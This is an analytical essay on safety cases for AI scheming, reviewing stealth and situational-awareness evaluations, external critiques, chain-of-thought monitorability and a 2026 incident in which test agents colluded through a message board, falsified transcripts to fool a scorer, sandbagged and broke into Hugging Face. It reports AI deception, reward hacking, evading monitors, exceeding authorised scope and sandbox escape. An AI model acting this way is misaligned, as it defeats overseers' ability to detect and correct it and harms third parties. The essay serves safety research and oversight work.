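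### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two arguments a developer can make. "Scheming inability" means that the model cannot work out that it should deceive its overseers and then do so. "Harm inability" means that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. If neither holds, the developer has to make a control argument, showing that its safeguards would stop a model that was trying to get around them.

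For a system capable of skilled concealment but not takeover, the first argument would fail while the second still held. If there were no gap between the two capabilities, both arguments would fail together, and the developer would immediately have to rely on control. The two arguments correspond only loosely to D and T, though. Balesni and colleagues count a model as able to scheme if it can do so in at least some settings, which is far easier than fooling experts for a year. They also count sabotage of a company's safety research as harm, which falls well short of takeover.

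They write the risk as a product of three probabilities: that the model can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. With invented figures of 10%, 20% and 5%, the risk is 0.1%. If the next model can certainly scheme and the other two figures stay the same, the risk rises to 1%. If the abilities that let it scheme also raise the third figure to 50%, the risk rises to 10%. Premise 2, that the abilities behind concealment are nearly enough for takeover, implies that the first and third figures would rise together.

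Balesni and colleagues also divide scheming reasoning by how easily overseers could detect it:

- **Visible** reasoning appears in the model's outputs, where a person or another AI can easily recognise it.
- **Obfuscated** reasoning also appears in the outputs, but in a disguised form that a monitor could miss.
- **Hidden** reasoning produces nothing that overseers can see, for instance because it happens entirely in the model's internal activity.

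The division matters for any test of inability, because a model might fail on purpose. Overseers can check its visible reasoning for signs of this. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought nobody could yet show that such monitoring was reliable for a model capable of hidden reasoning. By 2026, models were solving more hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Harm requires stealth

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues set out DeepMind's safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which first appeared in May 2025. The argument has three steps:

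1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth, which they put at the 95th percentile of human ability, and basic situational awareness.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.
3. So the model could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The first step compares AI models to employees. Phuong and colleagues argue that ordinary workplace oversight, such as code review and security monitoring, has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies. If AI models face oversight at least as strong, and resemble people in the ways that matter, they would need the same rare skill to succeed.

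Phuong and colleagues hold that harm requires stealth. The claim that skilled deception requires near-takeover-level capability is roughly the converse, that a system with enough stealth has almost everything it needs for the greatest harm. The premise doesn't imply this claim. Running a marathon requires being able to run a mile, but most people who can run a mile can't run a marathon. Similarly, stealth could be necessary for the greatest harm without being nearly sufficient for it.

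The thresholds make the difference plain. Let H be the level at which a model could do severe harm by scheming, and treat top human-level stealth as roughly the same thing as skilled concealment. The premise then puts H at or above D. A covert takeover is at least as hard as severe harm, so T is at or above H:

*D* ≤ *H* ≤ *T*.

DeepMind's premise rules out a model that could take over covertly before it could hide well. It is compatible with a gap of any size between D and T, including none.

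If anything, the choice of the 95th percentile suggests a gap between skilled deception and the ability to take over. One person in 20 is at least that stealthy, and almost none of those people could take over their employer, let alone a country. A model with the same stealth might have other abilities that people lack, such as working at great speed, but then much of its ability to take over would come from those.

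### The tests and their pass marks

DeepMind tested seven models: the Flash, Pro and Deep Think versions of Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers explicitly told the models to act covertly or break rules, so the tests measured ability rather than inclination. Each model usually made 50 attempts at each test.

The five stealth tests gave a model an official task, a secret goal and an overseer to get past. The overseer was usually an automated monitor that could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the 11 tests of situational awareness, the model worked as an agent on a simulated user's computer, where an unexplained restriction stood in the way of its task. The model had to notice the restriction and work out that it could change its own set-up.

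A model passed a stealth test if its score would have ranked in the top half of the people who attempted it. That is an easier standard than the 95th percentile, but too few people took the tests to support a finer cutoff (two of the tests had five people each). A model passed a situational awareness test if it succeeded in more than 20% of attempts.

The safety case holds for a model that passes fewer than four of the five stealth tests or fewer than nine of the 11 situational awareness tests. A model that passed every stealth test would therefore still count as safe if it passed only eight of the others. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that the exact numbers are "somewhat arbitrary".

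No model came near both limits. The best passed two stealth tests and three of the 11 situational awareness tests, and every model failed four of the awareness tests on every attempt. When the researchers told models about the relevant settings, they succeeded far more often, so the main difficulty was noticing the restriction.

The table gives the stealth results for the three Gemini models. Scores are out of 100, except in the hiring test, where the figure is the percentage of people who chose the weaker candidate and suspected nothing.

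| Stealth test | Flash | Pro | Deep Think | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a user miss a meeting and leave no evidence | 15 | 18 | 65 | None |
| Steer a hiring decision | 45 | 43 | Not tested | Flash, Pro |
| Gain by breaking rules despite occasional checks | 46 | 39 | 49 | Deep Think |
| Get secret information past a fallible monitor of all emails | 16 | 26 | 21 | None |
| Get it past an accurate monitor of some emails | 32 | 42 | 0 | Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

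### Good at steering people, bad at covering tracks

The first two rows differ most sharply. Five models never fully succeeded at the missed-meeting test and scored from 9 to 19, while the best of the people who tried it averaged 76. OpenAI's o1 refused the task, and Phuong and colleagues give only a score for Deep Think, which failed but came much closer to the human score. Most models found the information they needed to understand the situation but did poorly at turning it into a complete plan for leaving no trace.

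In the hiring test, people chose between two candidates. With an honest assistant or none, 97% chose the better one. When the assistant secretly worked for the weaker candidate, Flash succeeded without arousing suspicion 45% of the time and Pro 43%. Human researchers in the same role succeeded 32% of the time. The models were at least comparable to the researchers, though the samples were too small to show that they were better.

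Part of the models' success had little to do with cunning. Human saboteurs sometimes lied outright, and about 12% of their attempts failed because someone caught the lie. They also replied slowly, so the decision-maker relied on them less. When the researchers delayed Pro's answers, its success rate fell by eight percentage points, which accounts for most of its lead. Phuong and colleagues concluded that influencing people under time pressure is surprisingly easy.

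Results this uneven fit poorly with a single threshold D. The models matched people at one form of concealment but did much worse than people at another. The models' ranking also changed. Deep Think scored 65 and Pro scored 18 at leaving no evidence, but Deep Think scored zero and Pro scored 42 against the monitor that read only some emails.

D is better thought of as the highest of several thresholds, one for each form of concealment a job demands. A model that only gives advice may need little beyond the ability to steer a conversation. One that works alone for weeks, with access to email, code and logs, also has to deal with the records it creates. D could therefore be fairly low for the adviser and much higher for the agent, even if the same model did both jobs. This makes Premise 1, that reliable concealment takes a great deal of ability, more plausible for the agent.

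Flash and Pro were nearly tied at this kind of deception, but Pro, the larger model, aroused less suspicion. Whichever candidate they chose, 32% of people who worked with Flash became suspicious, compared with 17% of those who worked with Pro. This difference matters more than the near-tie for a model's ability to stay hidden.

Even Pro was far from reliable. If each hiring decision were independent, Pro would have about a 16% chance of getting through ten without arousing suspicion. The people it advised were also ordinary study participants, whereas D concerns experts looking for deception. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is anywhere near D.

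Failing the tests is more informative, provided that the model was trying. DeepMind made them relatively easy for that reason. Fifty failures in 50 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, but a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would soon be caught.

### Gemini since 2025

These scores are for models now several generations old, and later evidence is much less detailed. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the February 2026 release, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Pro on its tests for automated AI research and misalignment. Google judged the model too inconsistent to reach the level of concern and did not publish the details.

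*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* examines what the models do when nobody has told them to scheme. They misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the system running the scenarios pressed them harder. Gemini 3 models produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. These results measure inclination, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores.

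DeepMind has also changed the role of stealth in its safety policy. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* treated misalignment as an exploratory topic, with only illustrative capability levels. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Under the framework, tracked levels concern harm that is significant but not severe, so the company now has a reason to respond to a model's stealth before it could make the model severely dangerous.

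### What outside reviewers found

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers examined the safety case independently, working about a day a week for three months with little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that engineers developed for safety-critical systems. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion.

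Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked its logic, modelled the system and its surroundings, traced ways the AI could do harm, and weighed the test results. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter developers' tendency to look for confirmation. They applied the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it only as research.

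DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. They then looked for cases in which harm on that scale had needed no special stealth, and put forward two:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
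- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

One harmful change got through ordinary controls even though nobody in either company was hiding anything. The reviewers infer that a misaligned AI with the right access might need to get only one such change through.

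Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Both were accidents, whereas a saboteur would have to choose a harmful change and get it approved. Still, a reviewer who misses an honest mistake could miss the same change made on purpose. The examples seriously weaken the premise that severe harm needs top human-level stealth.

They do much less to settle how far D is from T. A saboteur who caused a CrowdStrike-sized failure would need to stay unnoticed only until the update went out. After the real CrowdStrike failure, people repaired the computers and carried on, whereas a takeover would have to survive attempts to reverse it. Severe harm (H) might therefore require much less capability than skilled concealment (D), and takeover (T) far more than either.

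The reviewers' other main objection was to the comparison with employees. It requires that ordinary oversight has generally prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies will watch AI at least as closely as they watch staff, and that AI resembles people in the relevant ways. The reviewers found no worked examples, case studies or data in support of the first, and called the comparison an intuitive analogy. (The human spies who passed years of official checks are a reason to doubt it.)

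DeepMind's researchers had already listed several reasons to doubt the other two. AI can act faster than a person and has more opportunities to do harm. It may write code that people can't follow, and a company may check its work less to save money. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either lower the stealth threshold from "top human level" or make a stronger case for its oversight of AI agents. Lowering the threshold would make the safety case expire sooner, because a less stealthy model would count as dangerous. Better oversight would justify the high threshold, because a model would need that much stealth to evade it.

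They also objected to accepting a shortfall in either stealth or situational awareness as sufficient, and advised requiring both. A stealthy model with little situational awareness might learn all it needs from the instructions and documents people give it.

The number of tests also overstates the evidence. By the reviewers' count, nine of the 11 situational awareness tests check whether a model realises that it must change a configuration file, so only about three tests are distinct. They thought only two of the stealth tests meaningfully supported the safety case: leaving no evidence of the missed meeting, and getting past the fallible monitor of all emails. They thought the hiring test measured persuasion more than stealth, which may help explain why the models did so well on it.

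The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weakly supported the same conclusion about real use. A deployed model may have memory, tools and other software that the tests left out. The reviewers also noted that engineers often require systems capable of severe harm to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

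### When a model might fail on purpose

DeepMind took no steps to detect or prevent sandbagging. This is a particular problem for a test of stealth, because the models the test is meant to find are the ones best able to fake a poor result.

A bad score on an inability test, like a clean record, gives overseers little evidence that a model is harmless if a dangerous model would be nearly as likely to get one. These tests are therefore most useful well below D and nearly worthless above it.

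This is a modest worry for the models of 2025, since most struggled to carry out a covert plan even when told to. But other developers have had similar doubts about their tests. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) claims that the company's model was weak at deception on complex tasks, but warns that the company was not highly confident in its efforts to draw out those capabilities.

Balesni and colleagues suggest training a model on examples of its best possible performance before testing it, to make it harder for the model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. This requires examples at least as good as what the model can really do. They also suggest testing models at regular steps of general capability, because a sudden drop in scores that had been rising from model to model would be a reason to suspect sandbagging. A large jump in capability between models could defeat this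 second method, because the first model able to sandbag might already do it well.

### Dropping the inability argument

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case for an imaginary customer, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose managers want a Gemini 2.5 agent to write the robots' software. RobotCorp's safety case originally included DeepMind's argument that the model is unable to scheme, but the researchers expect a future version to leave it out. This does not mean that DeepMind plans to withdraw the argument from its own safety case.

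The argument transferred badly for three reasons. The doubts about the original argument were still unresolved. It addressed only severe harm, while RobotCorp could not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million. It also assumed the oversight that exists inside Google, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model. Showing that a model is harmless only because people are watching it doesn't show that it is unable to do harm. Because the argument relied on this oversight, Barrett and colleagues say that DeepMind's inability argument was arguably a control argument all along.

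Separately from the RobotCorp exercise, they predict more broadly that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable models. They point to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

RobotCorp's revised case relies mainly on control. The company assumes that the agent writes code at least as well as its best reviewer, has read the whole review process and can spread an attack over many separate changes. Every change has to pass several independent checks that the agent can't alter, and the robots have physical limits that software can't override. RobotCorp can use this approach without knowing whether the agent has passed D, but it must show that the checks work against an attacker with these abilities. Most of that evidence did not yet exist, so the researchers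 changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to continue funding the work.

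## What AI systems up to 2026 show

If inability arguments are failing for the most capable models, some of those models may already have some of the abilities that skilled concealment requires. Researchers can test for this by telling a model to get past a monitor and counting how often it succeeds. This measures ability, but a model that can evade a monitor when told to might never do so unasked. The most detailed evidence of what models do unasked comes from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

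### Reasoning that overseers can read

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only a model's actions and outputs. But the advantage might not last. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a "fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

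Early in 2026, models could do little to disguise their reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with extra instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the models followed these instructions in between 0.1% and about 15.4% of cases. OpenAI called the result good news, because a model that can't edit its reasoning on request may not be able to disguise it from a monitor.

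The good news lasted about six months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the company's figures for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments). Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

A model can also reason without writing its working down, which leaves less to read. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results from a test of this by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about six minutes.

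Deciding whether a situation looks like a test, and behaving well if it does, probably takes much less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem. A scheming model that is only waiting to act might therefore not need to write down anything incriminating. Planning months of sabotage takes much more reasoning, and AISI found that even recent models struggled to keep specified content out of their reasoning when it ran to tens of thousands of words. For now, a model that is only waiting benefits more from the loss of readable reasoning than one that has a lot to hide.

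In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to identify how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### Getting past monitors on request

In another AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while an automated monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name Derwent.

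The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the version customers use would probably escape unnoticed less often. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

This is a large improvement, but Mythos does not yet conceal its escapes reliably. If it had to escape unnoticed ten times in a row, and the attempts were independent, its chance of success would be about 1 in 3,000. One escape might be enough, but the model would then have to stay hidden outside the sandbox, which this experiment didn't test.

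Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, is the more worrying result. OpenAI's safety overview reported that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could sandbag without detection and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. Overseers can therefore learn very little from a poor score on a test of dangerous abilities.

Astra appeared less impressive at recognising tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples when Astra was reasoning at high effort. If a scheming model recognised only that share of traps, never mistook a real opportunity for a trap, and met equal numbers of each, more than a third of the apparent opportunities it acted on would be traps. Astra's true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

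### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. Three outside researchers later spent six days at the company studying what went wrong: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible to do in the intended way.

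OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages through a service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking into anything. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to deceive it. Some built easier versions of the target software to swap in, some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and others volunteered to fail their tasks so that the rest could learn how scoring worked. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find information about the scorer. Many recognised that this was outside their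 task, but that rarely stopped them.

The agents were trying to beat a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They understood in general how such tests work but were wrong about this one, and because of that mistake they spent days on the attempt and broke into another company. A schemer that misjudged its overseers this badly would take large risks to hide things that nobody was looking for.

The agents' concealment was also uneven. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the agent had falsified the record of what happened. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial of the technique, with the preparations still visible in the transcript. They found no agent that successfully erased evidence afterward. The agents also left their written reasoning unaltered, even when they had described the whole plan there, including one agent's idea of giving the scorer a "sanitized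 fake trajectory".

Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. The clearest examples of hiding from people were bland descriptions attached to malicious changes, such as a file labelled as a test of metadata. No agent told a human what was going on, and the investigators found at most six that considered doing so.

### Ten weeks in plain sight

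The coordination had started long before ExploitGym. This timeline is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except for the date when Hugging Face cut the agents off, which comes from Wijk and colleagues.

| 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing on record |
| About 26 May | Some reached the internet, partly by using information in the notes | An internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access |
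| 26–27 June | They gained administrator control of the package service | Responders traced an alert to the test and its message board, and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use crashed the service | Responders found the break-in and took the service offline |
| 8–13 July | They built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July |
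| 19–20 July | They took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own computers | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it then linked its agents to the breach |

That last discovery came 69 days after the first note. OpenAI made the connection when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own breach.

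The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes two months in which nobody realised what the agents were doing. Some staff did see the message board within about two weeks, and responders saw it again in June, but nobody understood the full extent of the agents' activity. Even after the service crashed in July, the leaders in charge of detecting incidents did not understand the board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

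The 69 days are therefore a poor measure of the agents' skill, because even clumsy concealment can last a long time when overseers don't look or don't intervene. The agents wrote to each other under invented names on a shared service, where any curious engineer could have read their messages. OpenAI looked more than once and still let the tests continue. In Robert Hanssen's case, the FBI had records of his searches for his own name but didn't look at them.

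### What newer models do unasked

In response to the incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and that the company's new model, Astra, never did.

AISI found the opposite in simulated cyber tasks where the models could attack third parties outside the task's scope. Financial Express also reports those figures.

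| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters its written reasoning as instructed | 16.1% | 60.9% | Ability on request |
| Goes beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% | Unprompted behaviour |
| Completes a simulated attack on the software supply chain (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% | Unprompted behaviour |
| Serious misalignment flags in simulated coding work | Baseline | About half as many | Unprompted behaviour, as far as monitors catch it |

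In some of AISI's simulations, Astra invented identities and approached simulated developers to slip malicious code into their projects. It often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went past them. It did this far less when researchers stated that anything not listed was off limits.

That last result suggests a fairly innocent reason for the conflict. Astra may respect boundaries that are stated explicitly but overstep those it has to infer. But it may also have recognised that OpenAI was testing it. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and advises reading the results alongside the findings on test awareness. A perfect score on one test and a 29.2% failure rate on another do not justify calling a model safe.

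Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what it writes, but most of OpenAI's results suggest that it misbehaves less. If Astra could hide from experts whenever it chose to, it would count against the claim that skilled deception requires near-takeover-level capability, even if it is better behaved than Sol. Overseers of a particular model also need to know how inclined it is to misbehave, and greater control over what it writes makes that harder to measure.

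### Successful concealment leaves no record

OpenAI compared the models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks of the kind its own staff set, and monitors flagged Astra half as often as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitors may have missed more of its misbehavior. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 of these. If Astra produced 40 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times and been just as easy to catch, or it might have misbehaved 100 times with monitors catching only 40.

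Some evidence counts against the more worrying possibility. According to Forkast, the system card shows that monitors that see only a model's actions catch Astra more easily than they catch Sol. If so, a large hidden increase in misbehaviour would have to consist of actions that look harmless from the outside.

Lists of AI incidents, like the record of human spies, omit the deceptions that nobody detected. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies before the Hugging Face attack, according to The Decoder. A list of 45 incidents, for example, could result from catching 90% of 50 covert acts or 1% of 4,500.

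Overseers can roughly estimate how many covert acts they miss by using two monitors. Say one catches 40 acts and another, working independently, catches 30, with 20 acts on both lists. The first monitor caught two-thirds of what the second found, so it probably caught about two-thirds of all the acts, which puts the total at about 60. Together the monitors caught 50 different acts, so they missed about ten. This method works only for acts that each monitor has some chance of catching, and the estimate doesn't include acts that neither could detect.

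Researchers can avoid the problem by telling a model to misbehave, because they then know how many attempts there were. This is the main strength of AISI's sandbox experiment, but it cannot measure how often Mythos would try to escape without being told to.

Wijk and colleagues point out that sufficiently successful tampering in the Hugging Face attack might have left nothing in a transcript, so their evidence could be missing the worst deception. However, the trials they saw were crude, and if agents had progressed from these to tampering that erases itself, they would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill. They found none. This is a good argument as long as the agents were improving their methods step by step and sharing them on the message board, which they mostly were. It would be much weaker for a model that was already skilled when it made its first attempt.

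The transcripts were so long that the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that the model was "very credulous", and it often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have. A team of experts that relies on a model like this is easier to deceive than its members' qualifications suggest.

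### Whether the same systems could take over

Months before the attack, METR had assessed the agents that AI companies were using internally in February and March 2026. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that the agents could probably have started a small rogue deployment, with copies running on a company's computers without permission. This would likely have failed once people investigated or began shutting things down, and the agents could not reliably hide extensive tampering with logs. Robustly sabotaging a whole company would take human experts months, and METR saw no sign that the agents wanted long-term power.

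On that assessment, the agents had neither skilled concealment nor takeover-level capability. METR also connected the two, judging that a rogue deployment would fail partly because the agents could not keep it hidden or keep it going after discovery.

By July, agents had gone much further, running their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gaining administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure within 13 hours. OpenAI took the compromised package service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew of, but three days later other agents were exploiting a new weakness. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model used key material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator-level access.

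Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had read the transcripts, but her impression is difficult to turn into a number for T. In the invented example, where hacking required level 5 and physical logistics required level 9, the agents would have shown a lot of hacking and no physical logistics.

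People regained control. Hugging Face cut the agents off two days after they first ran commands on its servers. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and started rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, it had shut down the main model's whole family except for one little-used version, which it found six days later. The agents were trying to pass a test, though, so their easy removal does not show how well they could have resisted it.

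The clearest standard for Astra is the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold that OpenAI assessed it against. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. That is a very high bar for one ingredient of takeover, but it has no bearing on most of the others. OpenAI released Astra with extra monitoring whenever customers let it use tools, so its safety depends partly on control.

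The table puts the evidence on each capability side by side.

| Systems | Concealment | Escape or takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' internal agents, early 2026 | Could not reliably hide extensive log tampering | Could start a small rogue deployment, which would probably fail under investigation |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Falsified small parts of their records and left their reasoning readable | Broke into two companies' systems and lost access within days of discovery |
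| GPT-6 Astra | Can sandbag undetected when pushed, and sometimes evades monitors on request | Completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of AISI's runs |

Companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises a 24 November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that the most advanced internal systems have given deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that the sources described tests in which control was difficult or sometimes impossible. Some people must have recognised the explanations as deceptive, since the sources told Axios about them. The difficulties with control are more alarming for T than for D, although they fall far short of losing control of a country.

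### A visible gap or clumsy deceivers?

Someone who thinks the gap already exists can point to Astra, which can hide its abilities from its testers and sometimes evade monitors built by specialists, but hasn't taken over anything. That it hasn't taken over is weaker evidence that it can't than it looks, because a model might have the ability without having tried. But Astra runs under monitoring on its developer's servers, and nothing in its record suggests that it could run an economy or hold off a government, so it is very likely well below T.

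Whether it is above D is much less clear. Its sandbagging may be good enough, but it evades monitors only "sometimes", and D requires far more reliability than that.

The opposite reading is that the Hugging Face agents prove present systems are still clumsy deceivers. The agents crashed their own environments while experimenting, prepared for a check that didn't exist and wrote their plans where investigators could read them. This behavior fits the "sordid stumble" scenario, in which a misaligned system reveals its misalignment before it learns to hide it.

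But the agents seldom thought about human overseers and put little effort into hiding from them, so their behavior doesn't show that they were unable to deceive people. Their failures against the automated scorer are better evidence of clumsiness, since they tried hard to fool it and, as far as the investigators could tell, had found no general way to do so by 13 July.

The July attack does count against one version of the gap, in which AI becomes highly skilled at deception while still harmless in every other way. Those agents could break into a well-run technology company before they could hide what they had done. Premise 1 would lead us to expect that order if reliable concealment is unusually hard.

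Astra's sandbagging is evidence against the claim. To sandbag, a model has to judge what a weaker model would score and leave no sign that it is pretending. Both abilities are part of what premise 1 requires, and Astra had them without being close to running the world's infrastructure. This doesn't refute the strong form of the claim, because D also covers sabotage, cover stories and withstanding months of scrutiny. But it makes premise 2 harder to believe, since at least some of the abilities required for concealment have arrived well before the full set required for takeover.

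On this evidence, present systems have some of the skills needed to conceal their aims but can't do so reliably. The selection problem prevents a firmer conclusion, because a model that could would look like a well-behaved model with a clean record. The most useful experiment still to be done would give several models secret aims and ask them to hide those aims from a company's full oversight staff for several months. The staff would know only that some of their models had such aims. The number of models they failed to identify would be a direct estimate of *q*, and researchers could then test how capable those models were in other ways.

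## How long the gap would last and what warnings it would give

An experiment that takes several months is of little use if the gap closes sooner. The gap is a range of capability, so its duration is its width divided by the rate at which AI systems improve.

### From capability to time

In a 2025 forum essay on when scheming might first appear, a writer who posts as Strawberry Calm estimates that effective compute grows by about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, and possibly by six a year once AI automates AI research. If progress speeds up while systems are crossing the gap, how long the gap lasts depends on where it begins.

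| Where a six-order gap begins | Orders crossed at 1.5 a year | Orders crossed at 6 a year | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six orders below the point where AI automates AI research | 6 | 0 | 4 years |
| Three orders below it | 3 | 3 | 2.5 years |
| At or above it | 0 | 6 | 1 year |

Strawberry Calm puts that point at the level of a professional researcher, roughly the 100,000th most capable person in the world, and 12 orders above the models of 2025.

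The essay doesn't estimate D, but its forecast of when scheming first appears is a rough guide, because it assumes that developers remove the schemers they catch and that scheming becomes established only near D. If scheming arises, Strawberry Calm gives an 18% chance that it first appears at the "GPT-6" level, 37% at the professional level, 35% at the level of the best human and 10% at a superhuman level. These levels are six orders of magnitude apart, so a schemer that first appears at one of them could have crossed D at any point since the level below. At least 45% of the probability therefore falls beyond the point where progress could speed up, and after that point even a six-order gap might last only a year.

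The estimate depends heavily on how careful the company is. If weaker models haven't schemed, Strawberry Calm gives a 10% chance that scheming appears at the professional level in a careful company, and 50% in one where almost nobody takes safety seriously. That premise may be wrong. OpenAI staff saw their agents' forbidden message board within about two weeks and let the tests continue. If developers tolerate clumsy misbehaviour, scheming could take hold well below D, and the essay would be a poor guide to D.

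Its labels and dates are outdated. In 2025, "GPT-6" meant a model six orders above those of the time, which would have arrived in 2029 at the historical pace. It was not a forecast of what GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would be able to do. The essay's date for the professional level was 2033. By contrast, thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

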